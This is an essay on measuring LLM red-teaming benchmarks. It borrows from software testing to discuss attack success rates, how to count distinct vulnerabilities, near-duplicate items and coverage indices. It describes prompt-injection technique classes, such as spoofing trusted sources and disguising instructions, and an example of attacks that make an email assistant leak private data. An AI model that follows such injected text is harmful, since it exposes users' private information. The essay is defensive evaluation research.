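Language models now write many tests, and researchers often judge those tests by coverage alone. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, therefore repeated the 2014 coverage study and the 2018 mutation study with model-written tests. They took 318 Java methods with known bugs, each in a buggy and a fixed version, and had eleven models write tests for both versions. They ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 model settings in total. The result was 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

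Zhao and colleagues calculated each correlation in three ways: across the pooled suites from all the models, within each model separately, and across the averages for the 13 model settings. To control for suite size, they also repeated the analysis with 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests per method.

When the models had seen the fixed code, the comparison between models gave these Pearson correlations with the share of real bugs detected:

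| Score | All tests | 3 tests per method | 5 tests per method | 10 tests per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.53 (not significant) | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Models whose tests had higher branch coverage or mutation scores tended to find more real bugs, even when every suite had the same number of tests. But within a single model the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. Branch coverage could therefore help a developer choose between two models, but it was little help with two sets of suites from the same model. One likely reason for the difference is that a more capable model writes tests that both reach more code and check it better.

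The comparison between models uses only 13 points, so a correlation of 0.62, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlations also depend on how coverage is averaged. Zhao and colleagues calculated coverage for each method and took the mean, so every method counted equally. When they instead added up the branches of all the methods, which gives long methods more weight, the correlation for branch coverage with 10 tests per method fell from 0.86 to 0.35 and was no longer significant.

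When the models had been given the buggy code, however, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, whether Zhao and colleagues pooled the suites, looked within a model or compared models. One of the bugs shows why. A method that was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text treated "abc" as different from "abc" when the program stored them in different formats. A model that was given the correct code wrote a test requiring the two to be equal. When the same model was given the buggy code, it treated the behaviour as intended and wrote a test requiring them to be different. Both tests run the faulty method, but the second passes because of the bug.

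Mutation analysis can't help predict whether a test suite will find a bug already in the program, because it requires a suite that passes on that program. A tester would have to remove every test that fails, including the ones that expose the bug.

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that suite size was a confounder. In the pooled data, the correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was 0.03. They suggest that a model writes more tests for a method that needs more, so a longer suite is not necessarily more thorough. In the earlier experiments, researchers drew tests from a pool for the whole program, and every extra test could reach code that the others had missed. Whether size confounds the results therefore depends on how researchers build the suites.

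Coverage may also become less useful as models improve. Zhao and colleagues used models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 small Python classes. Among suites that ran successfully, coverage was near its maximum for every model and prompt, so it could no longer distinguish between them, but average mutation scores still ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%.

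### What carries over to red teaming

Red-teaming researchers also rely on proxies, such as a high ASR or a long list of harm categories, and these need checking against real faults. Just and colleagues could do this for software because they had a version of each program with the fault and one without it. For language models, the nearest equivalent would be versions of a model from before and after its developers fixed a known weakness. An item would detect the weakness if its attack worked on the earlier version and failed on the later one. Isolating the fix would be harder, though, because retraining a model can change its behaviour in many other ways. Even with ordinary programs, Just and colleagues discarded 80 of 437 reproducible faults because they couldn't separate the fix from other changes.

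Anyone running such a check has to report the benchmark's size, because a larger benchmark usually exposes more of a model's weaknesses. In the earlier example with techniques P, Q and R, model A had three faults, and three items drawn at random exposed an average of 0.7 faults. Thirty items from the same benchmark would expose an average of 2.7, so the larger sample would look almost four times as good even though its items are no better.

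The number of items can be a poor measure of size. Chen and colleagues point out that developers can merge many software tests into one, or split one into many, without changing what the tests check or the resources they use, and recommend measuring those resources directly. AgentDojo likewise reuses each attacker goal in many test cases. A fair comparison of two benchmarks should therefore also state the number of distinct goals, the attempts allowed for each and the computation used.

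A proxy that works for one purpose may fail for another. If researchers showed that models with a higher ASR on some benchmark later suffered more real attacks, developers could reasonably use that benchmark to compare models. But they still couldn't assume that when two sets of items are run on the same model, the set with the higher ASR is better at finding faults. Branch coverage similarly distinguished between models but not between suites from one model.

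Red-teaming items also resemble system tests, for which Niedermayr and colleagues found coverage misleading. Each item runs the whole model or agent, and the judge often checks only the end result. In AgentDojo's hotel-booking task, for example, the benchmark counted the attack as failed even when the agent had carried out one of the attacker's two instructions.

Using a model to write the rules for judging its own behaviour carries the same risk as generating tests from buggy code. If the model treats a harmful answer as acceptable, its rules may too, and the benchmark will then record a low ASR because of the fault it was supposed to find.

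## What counts as one distinct vulnerability in a language model?

In the example with techniques P, Q and R, we assumed that each technique exploited one fault, so the faults were easy to count. With a real model, a researcher has to decide which successful attacks expose the same weakness and group them into one vulnerability class. Two researchers who group the attacks differently can get different totals from the same results.

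### Crashes and bugs

Software testers ran into this problem with fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and saving the ones that crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so fuzzing tools are designed to discard duplicates. Researchers often compared tools by how many "unique" crashes they found.

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked these counts against actual repairs. They consider the definition of a distinct bug subjective but offer a workable rule. Two inputs that crash a program expose the same bug if the same fix stops both crashes. The fix has to be minimal, because a programmer who corrects two unrelated mistakes in one update has still fixed two bugs.

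Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiler-generated names readable, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. Developers had since fixed most of the tool's bugs, so they ran every input on 812 versions of the program and noted which change stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped nearly all the crashes.

The usual ways of discarding duplicates greatly overcounted the nine bugs. The fuzzer AFL treats a crash as new if the program took a branch that no earlier crash took, or skipped one that all earlier crashes took. This rule gave 57,044 unique crashes, over 6,000 times the number of bugs. Stack hashing, which groups crashes by the functions that were running at the time, gave 595 groups, and about 16% of them contained crashes from more than one bug. One bug was triggered by only two inputs, and both fell into groups with crashes from other bugs, so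 a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

Counting the wrong unit can also distort a comparison. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found far more unique crashes than AFL, and the difference was highly significant. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not significant. The problem persists in the fuzzing of firmware, the software built into devices, where *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes the same two errors, counting one bug as several and several bugs as one.

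### Why a neural network has no obvious unit

A programmer can usually point to the faulty lines of code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so a developer can rarely identify a few of them as the mistake. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) notes that the behaviour of deep learning systems depends on their structure, training data and training settings, and that one fault can have several valid fixes. Each fix may remove a different set of failures.

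Weaknesses also overlap. In the scheme that Bullwinkel and colleagues use to record attacks, one attack can exploit several weaknesses, and one weakness can need several mitigations. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that training one model on another's answers to harmless requests made the first vulnerable to jailbreaks that work on the second. The paper concludes that jailbreaks which transfer between models exploit the way those models represent text in general, rather than isolated loopholes. If that is right, counting a model's vulnerabilities may require first deciding how different two weaknesses must be to count as separate.

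### Ten attacks

Suppose ten attacks succeed against an assistant that can read and send email, and that all ten leak private information to an outsider.

| Main technique | What the assistant does | Where the attacker puts the text | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted source | Forwards a private email | Email, calendar, shared document, web page | 4 |
| Giving a reason to comply | Forwards a private email | Email, calendar, shared document | 3 |
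| Disguising the instruction | Shares a private file | Email, shared document, web page | 3 |

These attacks expose one vulnerability if the researcher counts categories of harm, three if they count techniques, and ten if they count each combination of technique, consequence and location.

### Category of harm

Counting vulnerabilities by harm shows developers which harms are possible, but it treats all techniques that lead to the same harm as one vulnerability. It also splits a single weakness into several, so if imitating a trusted source works for privacy breaches, fraud and malware, it counts as three vulnerabilities.

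*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares the share of unsafe answers with and without attacks across eleven hazards. Under attack, that share varied by only eight percentage points between hazards, but the change from the rate without attacks ranged from −2.6 to 15.1 points. Two hazards with similar rates under attack can therefore reflect different problems, because a model may have already answered plain requests about one but needed an attack to answer requests about the other. Attacks that supplied a legitimate-sounding frame or a structured format for the answer succeeded more often than those that only altered the surface of the request.

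### Construction technique

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, classify prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. They leave aside what the text asks for, how it reaches the model and how the attacker found it. To derive their classes, they held the attacker's request fixed and asked which other parts of the text an attacker could change. They found six, and each became a class:

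| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a defence can read the text | 8 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 |

The 34 techniques divide into sub-techniques. The PIAtlas paper lists 131, and the snapshot used in *AutoPI* (2026), the same researchers' work on automated red teaming, has 132. A count of sub-techniques therefore needs a version number.

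Technique labels group together attacks with different goals and delivery routes, which suits a researcher who thinks the model's weakness lies in how it reads text. However, attacks usually combine techniques. In the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median attack template uses three techniques from two classes, and 99% of templates include some instruction manipulation. Strict labelling would probably add instruction manipulation as a fourth class in the example of ten attacks. The labels also don't show which technique made a combined attack succeed.

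A researcher could instead treat each combination of labels as a unit, but the count then grows quickly, since the 4,663 templates contain 6 classes, 33 techniques and 631 combinations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides attacks more finely still. Its unit for running and scoring is a variant, in which every detail is fixed, so changing a data format from JSON to YAML creates a new variant. This is sensible for running tests, but counting each variant as a vulnerability would repeat the mistake of counting unique crashes.

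Even a correct technique label can cover different failures. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) applied the same nine attack transformations to several models and compared the likely openings of their answers with and without the attack. In Gemma 4, 76% of the harmful openings were not among the likely openings without the attack. In Qwen 3.8, 57% of the harmful openings were already likely without the attack but led to harm only under it. The paper treats these as observable patterns, not proven causes, but they suggest that one technique can work differently in different models.

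Researchers also disagree about what the techniques are. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found that no two classified attacks by how they are constructed in the same way. One listed 29 techniques and another listed five. Of the 29 schemes they compared, only 8 had a category for structural spoofing, although 76% of the attacks they sampled from a competition with live defences used it.

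Many schemes also mix different kinds of category. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu et al., 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism. One type is attacks written by another language model, and another is attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so an attack that a model writes over several turns fits both.

Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 categories in the 44 schemes required a seventh class. But they placed 709 of those categories outside their taxonomy, judging that they described something other than construction, which weakens the support for it. They also cover only prompt injection, so a benchmark of pure jailbreaks might need other classes.

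### Consequence, method and environment

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer unit in its system for attacking agents. It counts each combination of consequence, injection method and environment as one vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds. An unauthorised email that results from a fake action item in a calendar is one such combination.

The choice of unit greatly changes He and colleagues' results. The same successful attacks on an undefended agent count as 6 methods, 40 environments, 43 consequences or 96 triples. When they added three defences, one at a time, the number of triples fell by 7% to 19%, but all six methods still worked. The defence that reduced triples the most therefore closed 18 vulnerabilities if each triple counts as one, but none if each method does.

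Triples are useful to a developer because they show where the attacker got in and what happened next. They still group together attacks that differ only in their wording or in the user's request. But they count a general weakness once for each place an attacker can exploit it. If an assistant obeys any text that imitates a trusted source, connecting it to a new calendar adds a vulnerability to the count even though the model hasn't changed.

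The count also depends on how long the search runs. Each ASPIRE run proposes at most 128 tests, far fewer than the possible combinations, so a triple may disappear under a defence only because the search didn't reach it.

### Clusters of similar failures

Researchers can have an algorithm group similar failures instead of choosing categories in advance. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) did this for image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. They collected the images each classifier got wrong and used a separate neural network to describe each image as a list of 512 numbers. They added the correct label and the classifier's wrong one, compressed the lists, and used an algorithm to find dense groups. One classifier's 2,880 errors formed 187 clusters, apart from some outliers, and the researchers treated each cluster as a fault.

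A classifier can fail on similar-looking images for different reasons, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether the failures in a cluster shared a cause. They took the ten largest clusters for each of two classifiers. For each cluster, they retrained the classifier on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. The original classifier had got all of these images wrong. After retraining, the two classifiers got an average of 67% and 69% of them right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

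This is good evidence that the clusters reflect something real about the causes. The boundaries are blurred, though, since retraining on images from one cluster left a third of that cluster unfixed and corrected more than a quarter of the images in other clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. Some of the improvement may come from retraining itself, because accuracy on the other clusters hardly changed with the choice of cluster, staying between 27% and 29% for the first classifier. Retraining on the original data alone would help test this.

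*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeated the test on other data, including film reviews and Android apps, and reached the same conclusion. *CAFD* (2026), for example, still uses the method to count faults in image models.

Clustering attack texts has worked less well. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to turn their templates into lists of numbers, instructing it to represent how each attack was built, and then clustered the lists. The clusters' agreement with the technique labels was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The clusters largely reflected each benchmark's wording, so counting clusters would split one technique into several vulnerabilities.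 The number of clusters was also partly a choice, since the researchers had set it to 33, while an algorithm that set the number automatically found two.

Clustering the model's internal activity might avoid the problem of wording. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained classifiers to predict from this activity whether a jailbreak would succeed, leaving out one attack type at a time. The classifiers often did worse than guessing on the type left out, which suggests different attacks work in different ways. It could also mean the classifiers had learned superficial features of the attacks they were trained on.

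*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) describes a more direct test, subtracting the pattern of activity typical of one jailbreak type to see whether other types stop working. If they do, the types probably share a mechanism.

### Failures that one repair removes

The closest equivalent to a bug is a set of failures that the same repair removes. Security researchers already use a similar rule. The CVE Program assigns standard identifiers to publicly known security flaws, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise assigners to consider whether two flaws can be fixed independently. If one condition causes a problem only when another occurs, the two should count as one flaw.

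For a language model, the number of distinct vulnerabilities depends on the repair. Requiring the user's approval before anything leaves the account might stop all ten attacks in the example, so they would count as one vulnerability. Retraining the model to distrust imitated sources might also stop the attacks that give a reason to comply, but not the disguised ones, so the ten would count as two. If each attack's exact text had to be blocked separately, they would count as ten. Klees and colleagues could ask for a minimal fix because programmers can usually see which edits belong together, but there is no agreed way to identify a minimal retraining.

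Retraining also tends to fix only some of the failures in a group, so the researcher has to choose a threshold, such as half. The groups may then be inconsistent. Training on attack A might fix most cases of B, and training on B might fix most cases of C, while training on A fixes no cases of C. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies as an important research question whether robustness to one category of jailbreak improves robustness to others.

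Fixing one weakness can even make another worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case in which Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user pasted in.

Despite these problems, developers could adapt the retraining test from image classifiers. They would train the model on some of the attacks in a proposed group, then test it on the remaining attacks, the other groups and ordinary requests. The ordinary requests matter because a model that learned to refuse everything would block every attack, so it would seem to have had a single vulnerability that the training fixed.

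Outside researchers usually can't retrain a commercial model this way, so they must mostly count techniques or triples. They could first check on an open model whether attacks with the same label tend to disappear together. Coverage scores built on these labels also depend on the unit chosen, and two benchmarks' vulnerability counts are comparable only if both use the same one.

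## How do repeated and near-identical items distort the score?

A benchmark builder can turn one idea into many items, for example by writing a request for a phishing email to a bank's customers, then one for a phishing email to a shop's customers, and so on. One vulnerability can then lead to many successful attacks. This repetition gives some weaknesses extra weight in the ASR and makes the ASR look more precise than it is.

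Adding near-identical items to a benchmark can change a model's ASR even when the model stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has ten different goals and a model fails on one of them, for an ASR of 10%. If the builders add ten rewordings of that goal and the model fails on those too, the ASR rises to 55%. If they instead add ten rewordings of a goal the model resists, and it resists those too, the ASR falls to 5%.

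### How much repetition benchmarks contain

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, looked for repetition in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and the 200 standard requests of HarmBench. They used a small language model to turn each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and near 0 if the requests are unrelated. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to any other request reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise.

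For comparison, they drew random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The sizes have to match because a larger set offers more chances of a similar pair: 200 items make 19,900 pairs, while 520 make 134,940. These were the results at a threshold of 0.85:

| Benchmark | Requests | Unique requests | Unique problems in a maths sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
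| AdvBench | 520 | about 11% | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 84% | 96.5% |

The threshold makes a big difference. At 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests still have a near-identical partner, and at 0.99 over 11% do. In HarmBench, 16% of requests are duplicated at 0.85 but none are at 0.9. There is no agreed threshold. A low one groups requests for different harms that use similar words, and a high one misses paraphrases. The comparison with maths problems is therefore more informative than any single percentage, but it is imperfect because harmful requests in these datasets often begin with the same words, which can make them look alike even when their goals differ. Golchin and Wetter chose their language model partly to limit this effect.

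Counting only the requests with no near-duplicates understates how many distinct requests a benchmark contains, because each group of duplicates still contains one idea. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request per group at a similarity threshold of 0.9, 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests remained.

Repetition can also distort results across studies. Researchers often test on a small subset of a benchmark, and Golchin and Wetter point out that many requests in that subset may come from the same group of similar requests. StrongREJECT took 25 of its 313 requests from AdvBench, so averaging results over the two benchmarks counts those requests twice.

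In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked their 200 questions on dangerous biology and chemistry for near-duplicates by comparing characters instead of meanings. They split each question into every run of eight consecutive characters, ignoring spaces and capitals. The similarity of two questions was the number of runs they shared divided by the number of distinct runs across both. At a threshold of 0.8, 38 questions were redundant, leaving 162.

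This method finds copied text but can miss paraphrases. For example, "Reset my password" and "change my password" share 3 of 14 runs, a similarity of 0.21. The number of distinct questions may therefore be lower than 162.

All the redundant questions came from one source, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. It supplied 66 of the 200 questions but only 28 of the 162 distinct ones, so its share of the score was 33% instead of 17%. If models answer protocol questions more readily than the rest, this extra weight makes them look less safe. Jin and colleagues argue that duplication doesn't shift the average in expectation, but that is true only if models respond to the repeated questions much as they do to the others. They also calculated a version of their results that gives each question less weight the more duplicates it has, which removes the extra weight.

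### How repetition narrows the error bars

An ASR is an estimate, because the builders could have written other items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set and asks how far the score would vary from sample to sample. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For n independent items and an ASR of p, it is:

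SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An ASR of 30% on 100 independent items has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 21% to 39%.

Near-duplicates aren't independent, since a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. Suppose the n items form groups of m near-duplicates. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, and ρ the correlation between two results in the same group. The variance of a group's total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

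Var(group total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the n/m groups are independent of each other, their variances add up. Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(ASR) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the term in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate:

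n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 100 items in 20 groups of five, the effect on an ASR of 30% depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 56 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 33 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 24 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | 10.2 |

At ρ = 0.8, the confidence interval runs from about 12% to 48%, twice as wide as the simple formula gives. One item per group would have given an effective sample size of 20, so the other 80 items raised it by about four. Even endless rewordings of the same 20 ideas would never raise it above 25.

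Miller's formula for a clustered standard error uses the actual results of every pair of items in the same group, so researchers don't have to guess ρ. He applied it to three ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, so a model's results on the same problem in different languages were only loosely related. Because similar text doesn't guarantee similar results, researchers have to estimate ρ from the results themselves.

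Jin and colleagues estimate that treating their 200 questions as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. This would be right if every group were the same size and duplicates always gave the same result. But their groups vary widely in size, with up to twelve questions in a group. With uneven groups, m in the design effect is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which is 2.43 here. The factor could then be anywhere from 1, if duplicates' results are independent, to 1.56, if they are always the same.

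The problem may be worse for AgentDojo, whose original 629 test cases reuse 27 attacker goals. If results for the same goal had a correlation of only 0.2, those cases would measure the score about as precisely as 100 independent ones.

*AI Security Leaderboard* estimates redundancy from the components of its attack variants. It ignores components that all variants share and measures how much the remaining ones overlap between each pair. It uses this overlap as ρ, so two equally weighted variants count as 2 if none of their remaining components overlap, 1.33 if half do, and 1 if all do. This estimate can be made before running the attacks, but it assumes that attacks with similar components succeed and fail together.

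Running the same item several times also creates a group. A researcher who asks each of 100 questions ten times has 1,000 answers but only 100 questions. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating error bars, notes that most of the evaluation literature still reports scores as if they were exact.

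### Redundant mutants

Software testers have a similar problem with mutation scores, but there the repeated items are the planted changes, called mutants, rather than the tests. Just and Schweiggert (2014), in *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, call a mutant redundant if the results for other mutants already predict whether a test suite will detect it. One mutant subsumes another if every test that detects the first also detects the second.

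For example, suppose a line of code gives a discount if the customer is a member and the order is large. Common tools would plant ten changes in this condition. Four of them each alter the outcome for just one of the four combinations of customer and order. The other six each alter it for two or more combinations, so any test suite that detects the first four will also detect the other six.

Suppose a suite tests only two large orders, one from a member and one from a non-member. It detects eight of the ten mutants, for a mutation score of 80%, but only two of the four that aren't redundant, for a score of 50%. The redundant mutants raise the score because they are easier to detect.

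Just and Schweiggert found the same bias in ten real programs with a total of 410,000 lines. Including redundant mutants raised the mutation score of every suite they studied, and removing them cut the running time by more than 20%. According to *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018), Papadakis, Henard and colleagues similarly warned in *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment* (2016) that redundant mutants can make a testing technique look better at finding faults than it is.

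Redundant mutants raise the mutation score because a subsumed mutant is never harder to detect than the one that subsumes it. Duplicated red-teaming items, however, raise the ASR if the model is weak on the repeated idea and lower it if the model is strong on it, so a developer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Why not delete every duplicate?

Golchin and Wetter argue that testing one request from a group of duplicates is enough to judge how a model handles that harmful intent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It found that a model that refused a request once could still give a harmful answer when asked again in the same words. Paraphrases of a request can therefore get different answers too.

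Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, made up of 20 goals in five wordings each, and models C and D each fail 30 items. Model C fails all five wordings of six goals and none of the rest. Model D fails one wording of ten goals and two wordings of the other ten. Both have an ASR of 30%, but an attacker who tries all five wordings achieves six goals against C and all twenty against D. A benchmark with only one wording per goal could easily miss this difference.

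Benchmark builders can keep the paraphrases and label which ones share a goal. They can then average results within each goal before averaging across goals, so that a heavily repeated goal doesn't dominate the attack success rate. If they also report the share of goals with at least one success, readers can see how consistently the model responds to different wordings of the same goal.

Deleting duplicates can also make a benchmark worse at finding faults. Software developers face this risk when they shrink a test suite to save time. They choose some requirements, such as running every line of the program, and delete tests that aren't needed to meet them. Finding the smallest suite is computationally hard, so tools usually approximate it, often by repeatedly picking the test that meets the most unmet requirements until all requirements are met.

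Early studies disagreed about how much removing redundant tests weakens fault detection. In *Effect of test set minimization on fault detection effectiveness* (1998), Wong, Horgan and colleagues planted faults in ten Unix programs and found little loss, as they had in a 1995 version of the study. Yoo and Harman, in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, report that the suites with the highest coverage shrank by 44% on average but detected only 1.45% fewer faults. Rothermel and colleagues found much larger losses in 1998 with a standard collection of programs called the Siemens suite. More than half of their 1,000 test suites lost over 50% of their ability to detect faults, and some lost all of it.

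One likely reason is that the faults differed in difficulty. Every fault in the Siemens experiment was detected by fewer than a quarter of the tests, but only 41% of the faults in Wong and colleagues' study were that hard to find. Wong and colleagues also had a few tests that detected all or most of the faults, so a reduced suite that kept one of them would lose little. When Rothermel and colleagues later added a larger program, its reduced suites lost 8.9% of their fault detection on average. Deleting the same number of tests at random lost 18.1%, so using coverage to choose which tests to delete roughly halved the loss but didn't eliminate it.

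Later studies haven't settled the matter. *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction* (Zhang, Marinov and colleagues, 2011) used developers' own tests for four Java programs and found little loss in fault detection, but the faults were still planted. *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,478 occasions on which a real code change had made tests fail. In one project, a tool would have deleted 419 of 753 tests as redundant. A later change broke only one test, which was among the 419, so developers with the smaller suite would have seen no failure.

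Across the projects, reduced suites missed at least one fault in up to 52.2% of these cases. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every failing test exposes a separate fault. In one case, nine tests failed together and a one-line change fixed them all. The usual measures, such as how much smaller the suite had become, poorly predicted the loss in fault detection. On average, about 20% of the tests would have caught every later fault, but a developer would have needed to know which tests were going to fail in order to choose them.

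Benchmark builders who delete a paraphrase because today's models treat it like its neighbours may lose the one wording that exposes a weakness in a later model. Short benchmarks built with item response theory carry the same risk, because their items are chosen using models' past results. Yoo and Harman describe a compromise by Jeffrey and Gupta, who deleted a test only if it was redundant by two different criteria. Their suites were larger than those reduced by one criterion, but kept more of their ability to detect faults. A benchmark builder could delete an item only if its text closely resembles another's and both have given the same results on many different models.

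## How can coverage of attack types be measured?

The simplest way to measure variety is to list the known attack techniques and count how many of them worked at least once. Technique coverage is that count divided by the length of the list:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one successful attack / techniques on the list

In the example with techniques P, Q and R, model A failed on some items for each technique, so technique coverage on A is 3/3, or 100%. Model B failed only on P items, so coverage on B is 1/3, or 33%, even though B had the higher ASR.

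Like statement coverage, technique coverage counts each unit once, so repeated successes and resisted items don't change it. But the score depends on the model as well as the benchmark. The 100 items try all three techniques on both models, and B scores lower because it resists Q and R. A benchmark with only P items would also score 1/3 on B, but it wouldn't test how B handles Q and R. Researchers should therefore report how many techniques they tried as well as how many worked.

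### Diversity indices

Technique coverage gives a technique that worked once the same credit as one that worked fifty times. Diversity indices also measure how evenly the successes fall across the list. He and colleagues use two of them for ASPIRE, their system for attacking agents. If the list has K techniques and pₖ is the share of successes that use technique k, then:

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

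Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Entropy is 0 when every success uses the same technique and 1 when all K techniques have equal shares. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two successes, drawn at random with replacement, use different techniques. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K. The 25 successes against Model A split 32%, 48% and 20% among three techniques, giving an entropy of 0.95 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.63, out of a possible 0.67. Model B scores 0 on both.

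The two indices can disagree. Here are four imaginary sets of 100 successful attacks, scored against a list of four techniques:

| Successes per technique | Technique coverage | Normalised entropy | Gini-Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Entropy ranks the second set above the third because it gives a lot of weight to rare techniques. Gini-Simpson ranks the third slightly higher because squaring the shares makes the largest ones dominate, so it mainly penalises reliance on one technique. Technique coverage is the same for the first and last sets.

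Both indices can fall when a benchmark exposes more failures. If the first set gains 75 successes with its first technique, its entropy drops from 1.00 to 0.83, even though it keeps all its earlier successes. He et al. reduce this problem by calculating the shares from distinct vulnerabilities instead of individual successes, so repeating an attack doesn't change the shares.

Measured coverage also depends on whether attacks are categorized by method or by consequence. He et al. ran ASPIRE with four attacker models. The entropy of the models' injection methods was almost the same, between 0.77 and 0.79, but the entropy of the harmful consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest consequence entropy, used methods as varied as the other models' but mostly reached the same few consequences.

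### When ASR and coverage disagree

ASPIRE provides the clearest evidence that a higher ASR can come with lower coverage. It reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and maps possible routes to harmful actions from places where an attacker could insert text. Two language-model experts then propose tests in each round. The Explore expert targets consequences that no test has yet produced, while the Exploit expert builds on tests that worked or came close. ASPIRE updates the map after each result.

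He and colleagues ran the search with each expert alone and then with both, and counted the distinct vulnerabilities (triples) each search found.

| Search | ASR | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting had a higher ASR than exploring but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because the Exploit expert, when run alone, could only work on candidates from the initial reading of the tools. The experiment doesn't show how often ASR and coverage would rank methods differently on ordinary benchmarks. The combined search did best on both measures, so the experiment gives no reason to think that developers must choose between them.

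The same disagreement appeared when He and colleagues tested defences on agents from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. PI-Guard uses a trained detector to find injections. MELON runs the agent again with the user's task masked, to catch actions that don't depend on that task.

| Defence | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities |
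|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

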